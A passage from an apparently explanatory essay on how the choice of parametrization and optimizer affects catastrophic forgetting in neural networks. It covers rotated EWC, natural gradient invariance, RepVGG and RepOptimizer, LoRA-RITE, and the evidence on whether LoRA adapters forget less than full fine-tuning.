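If a poor choice of axes limits EWC, better axes should help. Rotating all of a network's parameters together would require an enormous matrix and destroy the network's layer structure, so Liu and colleagues rotate each layer separately.

1. They find the main directions in which the layer's inputs vary, and the main directions of the loss gradients at its outputs.
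2. They place one fixed rotation before the weight matrix and another after it, and adjust the matrix so that the layer computes the same function as before.
3. They compute the diagonal Fisher information in the new coordinates and train on the next task there, with the usual EWC penalty.

Rotation raised the diagonal's share of the Fisher matrix's energy from 41 to 74 per cent in one layer of a small digit network. It raised average accuracy after two tasks from 89.3 to 93.1 per cent on the digits and from 37.5 to 42.5 per cent on CIFAR-100. On photographs of birds and of human actions, the averages rose by two to three points, but accuracy improved only on the old task and was somewhat lower on the new one. After four tasks on the human actions, average accuracy was 37.2 per cent with rotation and 23.0 per cent without.

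The rotation kept the model class and the starting function fixed, so this comparison is cleaner than most. But Liu and colleagues trained with the Adam optimizer, whose steps depend on the axes even without a penalty, and they don't report a run with the rotation alone. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the optimizer.

A later experiment avoids that problem by applying the protection after training. Wu, Zhang and Raghunathan (2026), in *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning*, taught invented facts to an early version of the language model Qwen3-1.7B, then added the resulting weight change to the finished model. Before adding it, they removed the parts most likely to disturb old skills, choosing either changes to individual weights or directions in rotated coordinates for each weight matrix. Removing 0.1 per cent of the directions preserved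 mathematical reasoning as well as removing 1 per cent of the individual weight changes. Recall of the new facts was about 99.5 per cent in both cases. Both methods started from the same update, so the difference comes from the coordinates used to protect the old skills.

The same issue arises when a weight change is a product of two matrices. A penalty on the separate factors penalizes rescaling them even when their product stays the same. Zheng and colleagues prove that this penalty generally differs from a penalty on the product, because it doesn't account for how the factors combine. In their CIFAR-100 test, final accuracy was 86.4 per cent with the separate penalty and 87.9 per cent with the penalty on the product. The penalty on the product is still diagonal in the product's entries, so it also depends on a choice of axes.

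### Where the calculation becomes approximate

The closed formula requires squared error. With cross-entropy, the outputs affect one another's gradients, and a single matrix inverse no longer gives the minimum.

It also requires the features to stay fixed, because the starting Jacobian predicts only part of the drift once they change. Bennani and colleagues found that, in networks that were not heavily overparametrized, changes in the kernel weakened the protection that orthogonal gradient descent gives against forgetting.

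These errors can build up over a series of tasks. Hidekel and Raviv recomputed the first task's vulnerable directions after four more tasks and found that they had turned by an average of 26 degrees on Split-MNIST and 34 degrees on CIFAR-10. Some had turned by more than 80 degrees. A penalty based on the original directions then partly protects the wrong ones. Their experiments cover at most 20 tasks, and they give no formula for the accumulated error. If the features were truly frozen and the loss were squared error, the directions would not turn, and the recursion of Bennani and colleagues would stay exact for any number of tasks.

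## Changing the optimizer instead of the coordinates

Gradient descent measures its steps in the parameters the programmer chose, and the effects of coordinates in the preceding cases all depend on this. A sceptic can therefore object that only the combination of coordinates and optimizer has any effect, because if we adapt the optimizer to the new coordinates, the model learns just as it did in the old ones. A short calculation shows how far this is true.

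### Coordinates as a preconditioner

As before, the new parameters v give the old ones through w = g(v), and G is the matrix of partial derivatives of g.

1. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss with respect to v is Gᵀ·∇L, where ∇L is the slope with respect to w.
2. Gradient descent on v therefore moves v by −η·Gᵀ·∇L.
3. This moves w by G times as much, which is −η·GGᵀ·∇L.

So gradient descent in the new coordinates is gradient descent in the old ones with the gradient multiplied by P = GGᵀ. Such a matrix is called a *preconditioner*. If g is linear, P is constant and the equivalence is exact for steps of any size, with or without momentum. If g is nonlinear, P changes during training, and step 3 holds only for small steps.

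Conversely, multiplying the gradient by any fixed, symmetric, positive definite matrix P is equivalent to a linear change of coordinates, because P factors as GGᵀ. For example, we can keep the formula a + bx for the line through (1, 1) and get all three of the earlier predictions by changing the optimizer. The gradient with respect to (a, b) at the training point is parallel to (1, 1), and multiplying it by P can change its direction.

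| Coordinates to imitate | Rows of P | Direction in which (a, b) moves | Prediction at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + bx | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 5.5 |
| a + 10bx | (1, 0), (0, 100) | (1, 100) | about 9.91 |
| a + b(x − 1) | (2, −1), (−1, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |

In the two-number example, the preconditioner that reproduces the effect of the shared coordinates is the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), which is also the tangent kernel of those coordinates. A plain lookup table trained with this preconditioner generalizes and forgets exactly as the shared coordinates do.

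Other optimizers depend on coordinates differently. Replacing b with 10b makes plain gradient descent move the slope of the line 100 times as far, but sign descent, which moves every parameter by the same amount, moves the slope only 10 times as far. Under sign descent, the three formulas therefore give predictions of 5.5, about 9.18 and 1.

### Amari's natural gradient

An optimizer can also be designed to give the same result in all coordinates. In *Neural Learning in Structured Parameter Spaces*, Amari (1996) argued that a network's parameters form a space with its own geometry, and that learning should follow the *natural gradient*, the direction of steepest descent in that geometry.

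Steepest descent requires a measure of length. If a small step δ has squared length δᵀMδ, where M is a matrix called the *metric*, then the step that lowers the loss L most for its length points along −M⁻¹∇L. Plain gradient descent sets M to the identity matrix. The natural gradient measures a step by how much it changes the model's predictions. *Accelerating Natural Gradient with Higher-Order Invariance* (Song, Song and Ermon, 2018) derives that, for squared error, M is proportional to JᵀJ/n, where J is the Jacobian of the outputs for n inputs with respect to the parameters. This is the average over inputs of the products of the output's slopes, so δᵀMδ is proportional to the mean squared change in the outputs.

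In new coordinates, the metric becomes GᵀMG and the gradient becomes Gᵀ·∇L. If G is invertible, the step in v is

−η·(GᵀMG)⁻¹·Gᵀ·∇L = −η·G⁻¹·M⁻¹·∇L.

Multiplying by G to return to w gives −η·M⁻¹·∇L, which no longer contains G.

*The Natural Gradient by Analogy to Signal Whitening* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2012) compares the natural gradient to whitening, which mixes and rescales signals until they are uncorrelated and equally strong. The natural gradient is plain gradient descent in the coordinates that turn M into the identity, so at each point it replaces the programmer's coordinates with ones based on the outputs. *Natural Gradient Works Efficiently in Learning* (Amari, 1998) proved that learning this way from one example at a time is, in the long run, as accurate as the best estimate from all the data at once. The result also suggested that the long plateaus in training multilayer networks might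 shrink or disappear.

### The metric that software leaves behind

In *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, Agustinus Kristiadi, Felix Dangel and Philipp Hennig argue that this invariance is not special. Plain gradient descent also has a metric, the identity, which programmers omit because multiplying by it changes nothing. In the new coordinates v, the same metric is GᵀG. With that metric, the step in v is −η·G⁻¹·∇L, and w moves by −η·∇L as before. Standard software transforms the gradient by the chain rule but still uses the identity as the metric, so rewriting the model implicitly changes the metric.

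Kristiadi and colleagues conclude that any metric makes training invariant to reparametrization if we transform it correctly, so we should not choose a metric for its invariance. The natural gradient's metric merely transforms correctly without extra work, because ordinary code recomputes it from the network's outputs.

This explains why the answer depends on the coordinates, but not which answer to prefer. All three formulas for the line predict 5.5 if we start with a + bx and carry its metric along, and about 9.91 if we start with a + 10bx. To make the formulas agree, we have to choose one set of coordinates in which lengths are ordinary, and the mathematics doesn't determine which.

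### Why exact invariance needs tiny steps

Suppose a model has a single positive output, written as either w or u². The output starts at 1 and the target is 4. A natural-gradient step in w changes the output by η times the error. In u, the metric is 4u², so the step changes u by η(4 − u²)/(2u). With η = 1, the output becomes 4 in the w coordinates and 6.25 in the u coordinates. With η = 0.1, it becomes 1.3 and 1.3225, respectively.

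Both steps start in the same direction, but a straight step in u curves in w. The gap after one step shrinks as η². A smaller η also requires more steps, so over a whole run the gap shrinks only in proportion to η. *Invariance Properties of the Natural Gradient in Overparametrised Systems* likewise distinguishes infinitesimal updates, which agree, from finite ones, which generally reach different functions. Linear changes of coordinates don't create this gap, because they keep straight steps straight.

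The gap matters in practice because, according to Song and colleagues, users of the natural gradient usually set the learning rate near 1. They fitted a two-parameter Gamma distribution to 10,000 artificial data points using four parametrizations and a learning rate of 0.5. The ordinary natural-gradient update followed visibly different courses under the four parametrizations. Following the continuous path by numerical integration gave the same course under all four, but this takes too much computation for a large network. Corrections that need less computation, such as recomputing the direction halfway through each step, reduced the differences and sped up training.

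### The line again, with distances between functions

The line through (1, 1) is linear in its parameters, so a natural-gradient step of any size is exactly the same in all three formulas. The result does depend on the inputs at which we measure the distance between functions.

Every line through (1, 1) has the form 1 + b(x − 1), where b is the slope. Starting from the zero function, the natural gradient reaches the one with the smallest sum of squared values at the measuring inputs.

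- On the inputs 0, 1 and 2, the values are 1 − b, 1 and 1 + b. Their squares add up to 3 + 2b², which is smallest at b = 0, so the model learns the constant 1.
- On the inputs 0 and 1, the squares add up to (1 − b)² + 1, which is smallest at b = 1, so the model learns f(x) = x.

One step is enough in either case, with η = 1 for the constant and η = ½ for f(x) = x.

| Inputs used to measure distance | Line learned | Prediction at x = 10 |
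|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 1 | x | 10 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 − x | −8 |
| 1 only | depends on the coordinates | 5.5, 9.91 or 1 |

With an invariant optimizer, we therefore choose a metric instead of coordinates. The choice of metric may be easier to defend, because we can ask which inputs matter to us, whereas the reasons for writing 10b instead of b are usually accidental. But the training data, a single point in this example, cannot determine which metric to use.

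The last row of the table shows the usual situation for large networks. If we measure distance only at x = 1, M has no inverse, because changing a and b by opposite amounts leaves f(1) unchanged. The usual fix is *damping*, which adds a small multiple of the identity to M. In this example, the damped step points along the plain gradient of whichever formula we use, so the three original predictions return. Kristiadi and colleagues point out that the natural gradient's metric has no inverse in overparametrized networks and that practitioners rely on damping. Unless practitioners also transform the damping term, the coordinates still influence the step in directions that the metric doesn't measure.

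The natural gradient also changes what a model forgets. It replaces the tangent kernel JJᵀ with J·M⁻¹·Jᵀ. If M is invertible, the new kernel on the n inputs used to measure distance is n times the projection onto the functions that the model can produce. For a model that is linear in its parameters, any coadaptation left on those inputs therefore comes only from the model class. The two-number model can produce any pair of outputs, so no coadaptation remains. If we weight both inputs equally when measuring distance, training on input 1 now ends at (1, 0) even in the shared coordinates. The model then forgets nothing about input 2, but it also no longer generalizes to it.

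### Training branches that disappear afterwards

Image classifiers offer a practical test of the equivalence between changing the coordinates and changing the optimizer. *RepVGG* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) trained convolutional networks in which most layers had three parallel branches. One branch applied a 3 by 3 pixel filter, another applied a single-pixel filter, and the third passed its input through unchanged. Each branch had its own batch normalization, and the layer added up the results.

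After training, batch normalization becomes a fixed scaling and shift, so the branches can be merged. The single-pixel filter and the branch that passes its input through unchanged can each be written as a 3-by-3 filter with zeros everywhere but the centre. Adding the three filters then gives one ordinary layer. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs, for networks that all have the same structure after merging.

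| Layer during training | Accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|
| 3-by-3 filter only | 72.39 |
| With the single-pixel branch | 73.15 |
| With the unchanged-input branch | 74.79 |
| With both branches | 75.14 |
| With both, but one normalization after the sum | 73.52 |
| One filter plus a fixed identity filter | 73.51 |

The last two rows help explain the gain. When normalization comes after the sum, the branches only write one filter as a sum, which is a linear change of coordinates apart from the fixed identity. Adding that identity to a single filter did just as well, although it changes only the filter's starting point and the values towards which weight decay pulls it. The rest of the gain required normalization inside the branches. During training, this normalization depends on the current batch of images, and Ding and colleagues note that no single convolutional layer can reproduce the full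 block's training behaviour.

A follow-up paper, *Re-parameterizing Your Optimizers rather than Architectures* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2022), replaced the branches with a modified optimizer called RepOptimizer. Suppose a layer multiplies two filters of the same shape, A and B, by constants α and β and adds them, so that the combined filter is W = αA + βB. The gradient for A is α times the gradient for W, and any change in A is multiplied by α again in W. The same holds for B and β. An SGD step on A and B therefore changes W by α² + β² times as much as an SGD step on W itself, and this factor is again GGᵀ. A single filter with its gradient multiplied by α² + β² trains identically if it starts from the same W. When the branches cover different pixels, the multiplier varies across the filter and is largest at the centre.

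To choose the constants, they added adjustable scales to the network and trained it on CIFAR-100 images. They then used the resulting multipliers and starting weights to train a plain network on ImageNet.

| Training method, larger network | Accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|
| Plain layers, ordinary SGD | 76.91 |
| Plain layers, new starting weights only | 77.07 |
| Plain layers, gradient multipliers only | 77.42 |
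| Plain layers, both changes | 78.47 |
| RepVGG branches, ordinary SGD | 78.41 |

With both changes, the plain network matched the branched one and trained about 1.8 times as fast. Either change alone gave at most a third of the gain, so an experiment that transfers the preconditioner but not the starting point can badly understate the effect of the coordinates. Averaging the scales over each layer's channels lowered accuracy to 77.40, which suggests that differences between channels matter as well as the overall step size.

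The proof covers branches with constant scales, not RepVGG's normalized branches, so the close match with RepVGG is an empirical finding. Accuracies differed by no more than about a quarter of a point at all four network sizes. The experiments measured accuracy on a single task and did not test forgetting.

### Making two factors behave as one matrix

Redundant coordinates raise the same issue in language models. *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a model by freezing a weight matrix and training an addition Z = ABᵀ, where A and B are thin matrices. If we multiply A by 10 and divide B by 10, Z stays the same, but its next update changes. Under plain gradient descent, the part of the update that comes from moving A shrinks to a hundredth, and the part from moving B grows a hundredfold. Under Adam without momentum, the first part shrinks to a tenth and the second grows tenfold. The same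 imbalance determined how much the one-unit linear network forgot.

*LoRA Done RITE* (Yen, Si et al., 2024) calls an optimizer *transformation invariant* if all pairs of factors with the same product give the same update to Z. This includes pairs that differ by a rotation or any other invertible mixing of their columns. The paper shows that rescaling each parameter separately, as Adam does, cannot achieve this. Its optimizer, LoRA-RITE, updates A as follows, and B in the same way.

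1. It splits B into a set of perpendicular directions and a small matrix of magnitudes.
2. It computes the gradient for A using only the directions, which removes the effect of B's scale.
3. It normalizes this gradient with a matrix whose size is the rank of Z, typically 16 by 16 in their tests.
4. It divides the step by B's magnitudes, so that the resulting change in Z is the same however Z is factored.

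If A and B are single numbers, and we ignore the running averages, the step in A is the learning rate divided by B. This step changes the product by the learning rate, however the product is split between A and B. The full method also has to rotate its running averages at each step, because the directions change.

On four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, LoRA-RITE raised the average accuracy of Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma model from 54.33 per cent with Adam to 58.81 per cent, and that of the 7-billion-parameter model from 68.71 to 76.91 per cent. Yen and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each optimizer on each data set, so a poorly chosen rate is unlikely to explain the gap.

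It's less clear how much of the gain comes from invariance. Lamb, an optimizer that is invariant to the relative scale of the factors but not to other mixing, reached 57.18 and 74.69. This suggests that scale accounts for most of the improvement, but Lamb also differs from Adam in how it sets the size of each layer's step. When the 7-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 1,600 tasks together, Lamb matched the exact answer slightly less often than Adam, while LoRA-RITE remained ahead. Yen and colleagues report that an earlier method that was fully invariant but lacked momentum and adaptive steps did worse than Adam, so invariance alone is not enough for good results. The experiments don't measure forgetting.

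### The same product under gradient and sign descent

We can also keep the coordinates fixed and change the optimizer. In March 2026, Jacobs and colleagues analyzed a family of optimizers indexed by a number q, which ranges from 2 (gradient flow) to 1 (sign descent, their stand-in for Adam). They studied models in which each coefficient is a product of separate weights, as in the diagonal networks.

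With two weights m and w, training conserves |m|^q − |w|^q, which gives the earlier conservation laws for gradient flow when q = 2 and sign descent when q = 1. The product mw changes at a rate proportional to |m|^q + |w|^q. If w starts at 0 and m at 0.01, this factor is 0.0001 under gradient flow and 0.01 under sign descent. With three weights, two starting at 0.01 and the third at 0, the factors are 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴. The plateau at the start of training therefore comes from combining the product form with gradient descent, and sign descent leaves it much sooner.

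Changing the optimizer also changes the preference for sparse solutions. *Decoupled* weight decay shrinks the weights directly rather than through the loss. When each coefficient b is a product of two weights that start balanced, this decay acts like an L1 penalty under gradient flow, but under sign descent it acts like a penalty on |b|^1.5, which favours sparsity less. The sign descent penalty approaches L1 only as the number of weights in each product grows. In an ImageNet test, Jacobs and colleagues wrote the weights of a residual network as products. As the analysis predicts, training with AdamW (Adam with decoupled decay) made the weights sparse only when the products were long and the decay was strong.

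In their fine-tuning experiments, a pretrained residual network reached 19.2 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with SGD and 95.2 per cent with Adam, both at small learning rates. Most of that gap reflects step size, because SGD reached 93.6 per cent once they tuned its rate. On a set of flower photographs, a larger gap remained after tuning, with 62.1 per cent for SGD and 80.5 per cent for Adam. The theory covers only models whose coefficients have separate weights, so it offers a possible explanation for these results but does not establish it.

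### Which part of the objection holds

The objection is correct for a fixed, invertible, linear change of coordinates under gradient descent. We can describe the result as an effect of either the parametrization or a preconditioner, and we cannot determine which description is right by measuring the learned functions. A claim that one parametrization leads to less forgetting than another is therefore incomplete unless it names the optimizer.

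In practice, though, the optimizer is usually SGD or Adam, and neither corrects for a general change of coordinates. Whoever writes the model's code therefore also chooses the metric, often without knowing it. An exact correction is rarely feasible, because the full metric of a network with a billion parameters has 10¹⁸ entries. LoRA-RITE is practical because it only needs small matrices for each pair of factors.

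Factored networks also limit the equivalence between changing the optimizer and changing the coordinates. The product W = W2W1 generally doesn't determine its own next update, so an optimizer acting directly on W could imitate the factored network only by also storing and updating W2W2ᵀ and W1ᵀW1. These matrices would hold the information in the hidden weights, including whatever those weights retain from earlier tasks.

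## Low-rank adapters against full fine-tuning

LoRA is the most popular alternative to *full fine-tuning*, which lets every weight of a pretrained model change directly. LoRA saves memory, and many practitioners also expect it to protect what the model already knows. Researchers have disputed whether it does since 2024, and the question is hard to settle partly because LoRA changes two things at once. It limits which weight matrices training can reach, which shrinks the model class, and it writes the change in the weights as a product of two factors, which alters the coordinates.

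### LoRA's first update

Let W be the frozen pretrained matrix, with m rows and n columns. With an adapter, the network uses

W + (α/r)·BA,

where B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The number r is the adapter's *rank*, and α is a constant that the user sets. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the model at first computes exactly what it did before.

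*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) derives the first step of gradient descent. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the whole weight matrix, and η the learning rate.

1. By the chain rule, the slope with respect to B is (α/r)·GAᵀ. The slope with respect to A is (α/r)·BᵀG, which is zero because B is zero.
2. So the first step leaves A alone and moves B to −η·(α/r)·GAᵀ.
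3. The weight matrix therefore changes by (α/r)·BA = −η·(α/r)²·G·AᵀA.

Full fine-tuning would change it by −η·G. Apart from a constant, LoRA's first update is the full gradient multiplied by AᵀA, a preconditioner that depends on the random numbers in A. (With Adam, each entry of B moves by about the learning rate in the direction that lowers the loss, so the formula no longer holds exactly.)

A linear model with a single output unit, given the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), shows the effect. Its outputs on the two inputs are its two weights. Suppose both weights start at 0, α/r is 1, and A is randomly drawn as (0.6, 0.8). We train the first output towards 1. Full fine-tuning changes only the first weight. LoRA's first step changes the two weights in the ratio 0.36 to 0.48, so the untrained output moves a third further than the trained one. After that, A changes too, and the adapter behaves like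 the one-unit linear network, with B as the shared weight. The same conservation law implies that the second output is about 0.73 when the first reaches 1.

This adapter can produce any pair of weights, because a matrix with one row has rank at most 1. Its model class and starting function are the same as in full fine-tuning, so the 0.73 is due to the coordinates alone. A different random A could have lowered the second output instead, but either change raises the old loss if the old answer was right.

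LoRA can make two tasks interfere that would not have done so under full fine-tuning, particularly at low rank. For two inputs x and x′ to a layer, the tangent kernel of full fine-tuning contains the factor x·x′, while LoRA's kernel at the start of training contains Ax·Ax′, where A is the adapter's random down-projection matrix. The two factors are proportional when averaged over random draws of A, but not in a single draw. If x and x′ are perpendicular and of equal length, x·x′ is zero, but the magnitude of Ax·Ax′ is typically about 1/√r of Ax·Ax, where r is the rank. That is a quarter at rank 16 and a sixteenth at rank 256.

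### What the rank rules out

The rank of a matrix is the number of linearly independent columns it has. The adapter's update BA has rank at most r, so it cannot represent most of the changes that full fine-tuning can make to a weight matrix. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, full fine-tuning trains about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 adapter trains 131,072.

As with the factored linear networks, this restriction disappears once r is at least the smaller of m and n. A full-rank adapter then has the same model class and starting function as full fine-tuning, so comparing them would isolate the effect of the parametrization, provided the experimenter tuned the learning rate for each. The parametrizations would still differ a good deal, because for a large square matrix A of random numbers, AᵀA scales some directions by up to four times the average and others by almost zero.

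Most experiments compare full fine-tuning with ranks far below this, so they measure the smaller model class and the product form together.

### "Learns less and forgets less"

The best-known claim comes from Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on code and on mathematics. For each subject they tried continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens of raw text, and instruction fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs. They measured learning by the share of Python problems (HumanEval) or school mathematics problems (GSM8K) the model solved, and retention by its average score on three tests of common sense and school science.

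| Training data | New task, full | New task, LoRA | Retention, full | Retention, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text | 26.3 | 22.4 | 54.5 | 61.7 |
| Code, instructions | 49.7 | 49.8 | 41.4 | 50.9 |
| Mathematics, raw text | 29.3 | 20.3 | 61.3 | 61.6 |
| Mathematics, instructions | 64.2 | 63.4 | 55.9 | 56.7 |

The new-task columns give each method's best score, in per cent, and the retention columns give scores late in training, so the scores in a row don't always come from the same model. The LoRA figures are for rank 256, except 50.9, which is for rank 64.

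Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA learned clearly less than full fine-tuning from raw text, but nearly as much from instructions. LoRA retained much more of the model's earlier abilities after training on code, but hardly more after training on mathematics. Lower ranks generally learned less and forgot less. The weight changes made by full fine-tuning had ranks 10 to 100 times those of typical LoRA adapters, which may explain why LoRA learned less from raw text.

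"LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less" qualifies the claim in its title. A model that changes less will trivially forget less, so the paper asks whether LoRA forgets less at the same level of learning. On code it seemed to, at least in instruction fine-tuning, where the rank-256 adapter matched full fine-tuning and retained more. On mathematics, full fine-tuning had the better trade-off between learning and forgetting. The experiments used the learning rate at which each method learned best, chosen from a wide search, and traced the trade-off by varying the length of training. They therefore don't show the trade-off for full fine-tuning at a lower learning rate.

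### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the weights after full fine-tuning and after LoRA by splitting each weight matrix into patterns of different strengths, as in the analysis of linear networks. Full fine-tuning left the strongest patterns nearly unchanged, whereas some of the strongest patterns after LoRA were new.

An *intruder dimension* is a pattern in the fine-tuned matrix whose cosine similarity with every pretrained pattern is below a chosen threshold. Such a pattern can exist even though the pretrained patterns span the whole space, because in 768 dimensions a vector spread evenly over 768 perpendicular directions has a cosine similarity of only 0.036 with each.

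In Llama-2-7B, adapters of ranks up to 256 produced intruders among the ten strongest patterns of a matrix, while full fine-tuning almost never did. The intruders disappeared at rank 2,048 when the model was trained on mathematics. Low rank may not be the only cause, because intruders became much rarer when Shuttleworth and colleagues froze A, with all its singular values set to 1, and trained only B. With A frozen, LoRA is a linear change of coordinates on a restricted set of matrices, so this result suggests that training A and B as a product also contributes. But freezing A also shrinks the model class further, so the test doesn't fully separate the two causes.

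Fine-tuned models with more intruders tended to forget more. The rank correlation between the number of intruders and the amount of forgetting was 0.97 across the fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa, a smaller language model, and 0.59 in Llama-2-7B. To test for causation, the 2025 version of the paper takes the strongest intruder in each matrix of a finished model and multiplies its strength by a factor λ below 1, with no further training.

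| Model, data and adapter rank | λ | Change in test accuracy, % | Change in forgetting, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics, 256 | 0.3 | −0.1 | −33.3 |
| Same | 0.5 | +1.8 | −25.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics, 16 | 0.3 | −15.0 | −46.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, code, 256 | 0.3 | −4.3 | −12.8 |
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions, 8 | 0.7 | 0.0 | −33.2 |

The paper's most striking result is in the first row, where forgetting fell by a third and accuracy by 0.1 per cent. The trade-off in the third row is much worse. As a control, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened a pretrained pattern next to the intruder in RoBERTa, and the model then forgot more and did worse on the new task. So the intruders cause some of LoRA's forgetting. But they can't explain the difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning, because in the paper's single-task tests with α = 2r, the fully fine-tuned RoBERTa models had almost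 no intruders and still forgot more than the LoRA models, at about the same accuracy on the new task.

### When LoRA forgets more

That result depends on α. With α fixed at 8 at every rank, high-rank adapters also had many intruders and forgot much more, although they reached the same accuracy on the new task. At rank 64, the factor α/r is then sixteen times smaller than with α = 2r. This factor does not change which functions the model can represent, so the difference must come from the parametrization and the learning rate used with it.

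The result also reversed when RoBERTa learned six tasks in succession, with low-rank adapters forgetting more than full fine-tuning. After each task, Shuttleworth and colleagues merged the adapter into the weights and started a new one. Before each test they retrained the task's output layer, so the scores show whether the features still supported the task. At rank 1, accuracy on each of the first three tasks eventually fell below that of the pretrained model. Higher ranks behaved more like full fine-tuning and retained slightly more on the first task.

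Intruder dimensions accumulated from task to task, which fits the scaling experiment. The random overlap in LoRA's first update could also contribute, since it is largest at low rank and each adapter draws a new A. Nobody has tested that explanation directly.

### Full-rank adapters

Shuttleworth and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa with full-rank adapters. The smaller dimension of RoBERTa's weight matrices is 768, so an adapter of rank 768 can make any change to them. In the first version of the paper, from 2024, these adapters forgot more of the pretraining data than full fine-tuning did, at about the same accuracy on the new task. Adapters of rank 64 forgot less than full fine-tuning, and those of rank 1 forgot more.

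This experiment is the closest to a clean test in the literature on LoRA and forgetting, and its result is unfavorable to LoRA, but the evidence is weak. The experiment held the product of α and the learning rate constant across ranks instead of tuning the learning rate at each rank. The 2025 version, which uses retrained models, no longer finds that rank 1 forgets more than full fine-tuning on a single task, and it omits forgetting results for rank 768.

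For models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the paper reports the *effective rank* of the weight changes, an estimate of how many directions carry most of a change. Full fine-tuning consistently gave values above 400. Rank-768 adapters gave values above about 100 with α = 2r and below 50 with α = 8. All three setups could have made the same changes, yet the adapters concentrated theirs in far fewer directions. The factored linear networks had a similar tendency, learning strong patterns first and weak ones late. The learning rates were not matched, so some of the difference may reflect how far the weights had moved in each run.

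### Learning at the right rate

*LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025 by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, covers the learning half of the claim. They fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with adapters of ranks from 1 to 512, and searched for the best learning rate in every condition. On two sets of instruction and reasoning data, high-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning had nearly the same learning curves. Lower ranks followed the same curve at first but then fell behind, and the lower the rank, the sooner this happened. In reinforcement learning, where the model gets only a reward for each answer, even rank 1 kept up with full fine-tuning.

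How closely LoRA matches full fine-tuning depends on which layers have adapters. Adapters on the attention layers alone did clearly worse than adapters on the other large layers, even with the same number of parameters. The layers with the most parameters usually dominate the tangent kernel, which may explain the difference. If adapters cover those layers, LoRA's kernel is close to that of full fine-tuning, and early training should be similar.

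LoRA also needs a much higher learning rate to match full fine-tuning. Its best rate was about ten times as high, and a fit to 14 models put the ratio at 9.8. Thinking Machines has no theory that explains this ratio. A simple argument implies that it should equal the model's width divided by 2α, which would be 64 for a width of 4,096 and the α of 32 used in these experiments. The ratio would then change with the width, but the measured ratio did not.

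The best learning rate hardly depended on the rank r, and the adapter's 1/r scaling explains why. BA is a sum of r products, each of one column of B and one row of A. All r products start from the same random distribution, so their first changes have the same expected value. Dividing the sum by r turns it into an average, whose expected first change doesn't depend on r.

LoRA seems to have four settings to tune: α, the starting scale of A, and separate learning rates for A and B. Under Adam, only two combinations of them matter. Suppose we multiply the starting scale and learning rate of A by p, multiply the learning rate of B by q, and divide α by pq. A is then p times as large throughout training and B is q times as large, but α cancels both factors, so the model follows exactly the same path. What remains is

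- α × (starting scale of A) × (learning rate of B), which sets the size of the first updates, and
- (starting scale of A) ÷ (learning rate of A), which sets how many steps it takes to change A substantially.

Several proposed improvements to LoRA adjust the second quantity. Raising α and lowering both learning rates to compensate has the same effect as making A change more slowly. A study that varies α alone therefore also changes the speed of the first updates.

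One difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning remained after tuning. On a set of 10,000 reasoning examples, LoRA's performance fell more as the *batch size*, the number of examples averaged in each step, increased. The gap was small at a batch size of 32. Raising the rank didn't reduce it at larger sizes, so the restricted model class is an unlikely cause. Thinking Machines attributes the gap to LoRA's product form. This result is the best evidence from large language models that LoRA's parametrization affects learning, though both methods did best with small batches. The experiments did not measure forgetting.

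### Sweeping the learning rate

In *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (May 2026), Liu, Wang and Zhang examined learning and forgetting together. They fine-tuned models at several learning rates, saved checkpoints during training, and plotted each checkpoint by how much it had learned and how much it had retained. The outer edge of a method's points is its learning-forgetting frontier.

They pretrained small GPT-2-style models of about 123 million parameters, then fine-tuned them either with adapters of ranks 4 to 128 or by training all the weights. They also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the mathematics instructions that Biderman and colleagues had used, with adapter ranks of 16 to 256. Full fine-tuning gave a better tradeoff between learning and forgetting in both models. For any LoRA checkpoint, they could find a fully fine-tuned one that had forgotten less and learned at least as much. Among the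 GPT-2 adapters, higher ranks generally came closer to the tradeoff of full fine-tuning.

LoRA learned less and forgot less than full fine-tuning when the comparison included only the learning rate at which each method learned most, which matches the older finding. At lower rates, full fine-tuning tended to learn more and forget less than LoRA. A user who wants to preserve old abilities can therefore lower the learning rate instead of switching to LoRA.

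The learning-rate search seems fair to LoRA. The lowest rate tried for LoRA was ten times the lowest for full fine-tuning on GPT-2, in line with the ratio from Thinking Machines, and five times on Llama. The batch size of 128 may have disadvantaged LoRA somewhat, since LoRA performs worse with large batches. That disadvantage would still come from LoRA's parametrization, but a smaller batch might reduce it.

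Code is a larger gap in the evidence. At 7 billion parameters, Liu and colleagues tested only mathematics, where Biderman and colleagues had already found that full fine-tuning had the better trade-off. The detailed settings for GPT-2 list LoRA runs only on mathematics. LoRA's apparent advantage on code in the larger model may also disappear after a learning-rate sweep, but these experiments don't show that it does.

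### The optimizer from pretraining

Liu and colleagues also found that the optimizer affects how much a model forgets during full fine-tuning. They pretrained one GPT-2 model with AdamW and another with *Muon*, a newer optimizer that treats each layer's weights as a matrix and moves it by similar amounts in all its main directions. They then fine-tuned each model with both optimizers on mathematics, code and general instructions. In every case, using the pretraining optimizer again gave the best trade-off between learning and forgetting, so neither optimizer preserves old knowledge better on both models. SGD learned the new tasks reasonably well but forgot much more.

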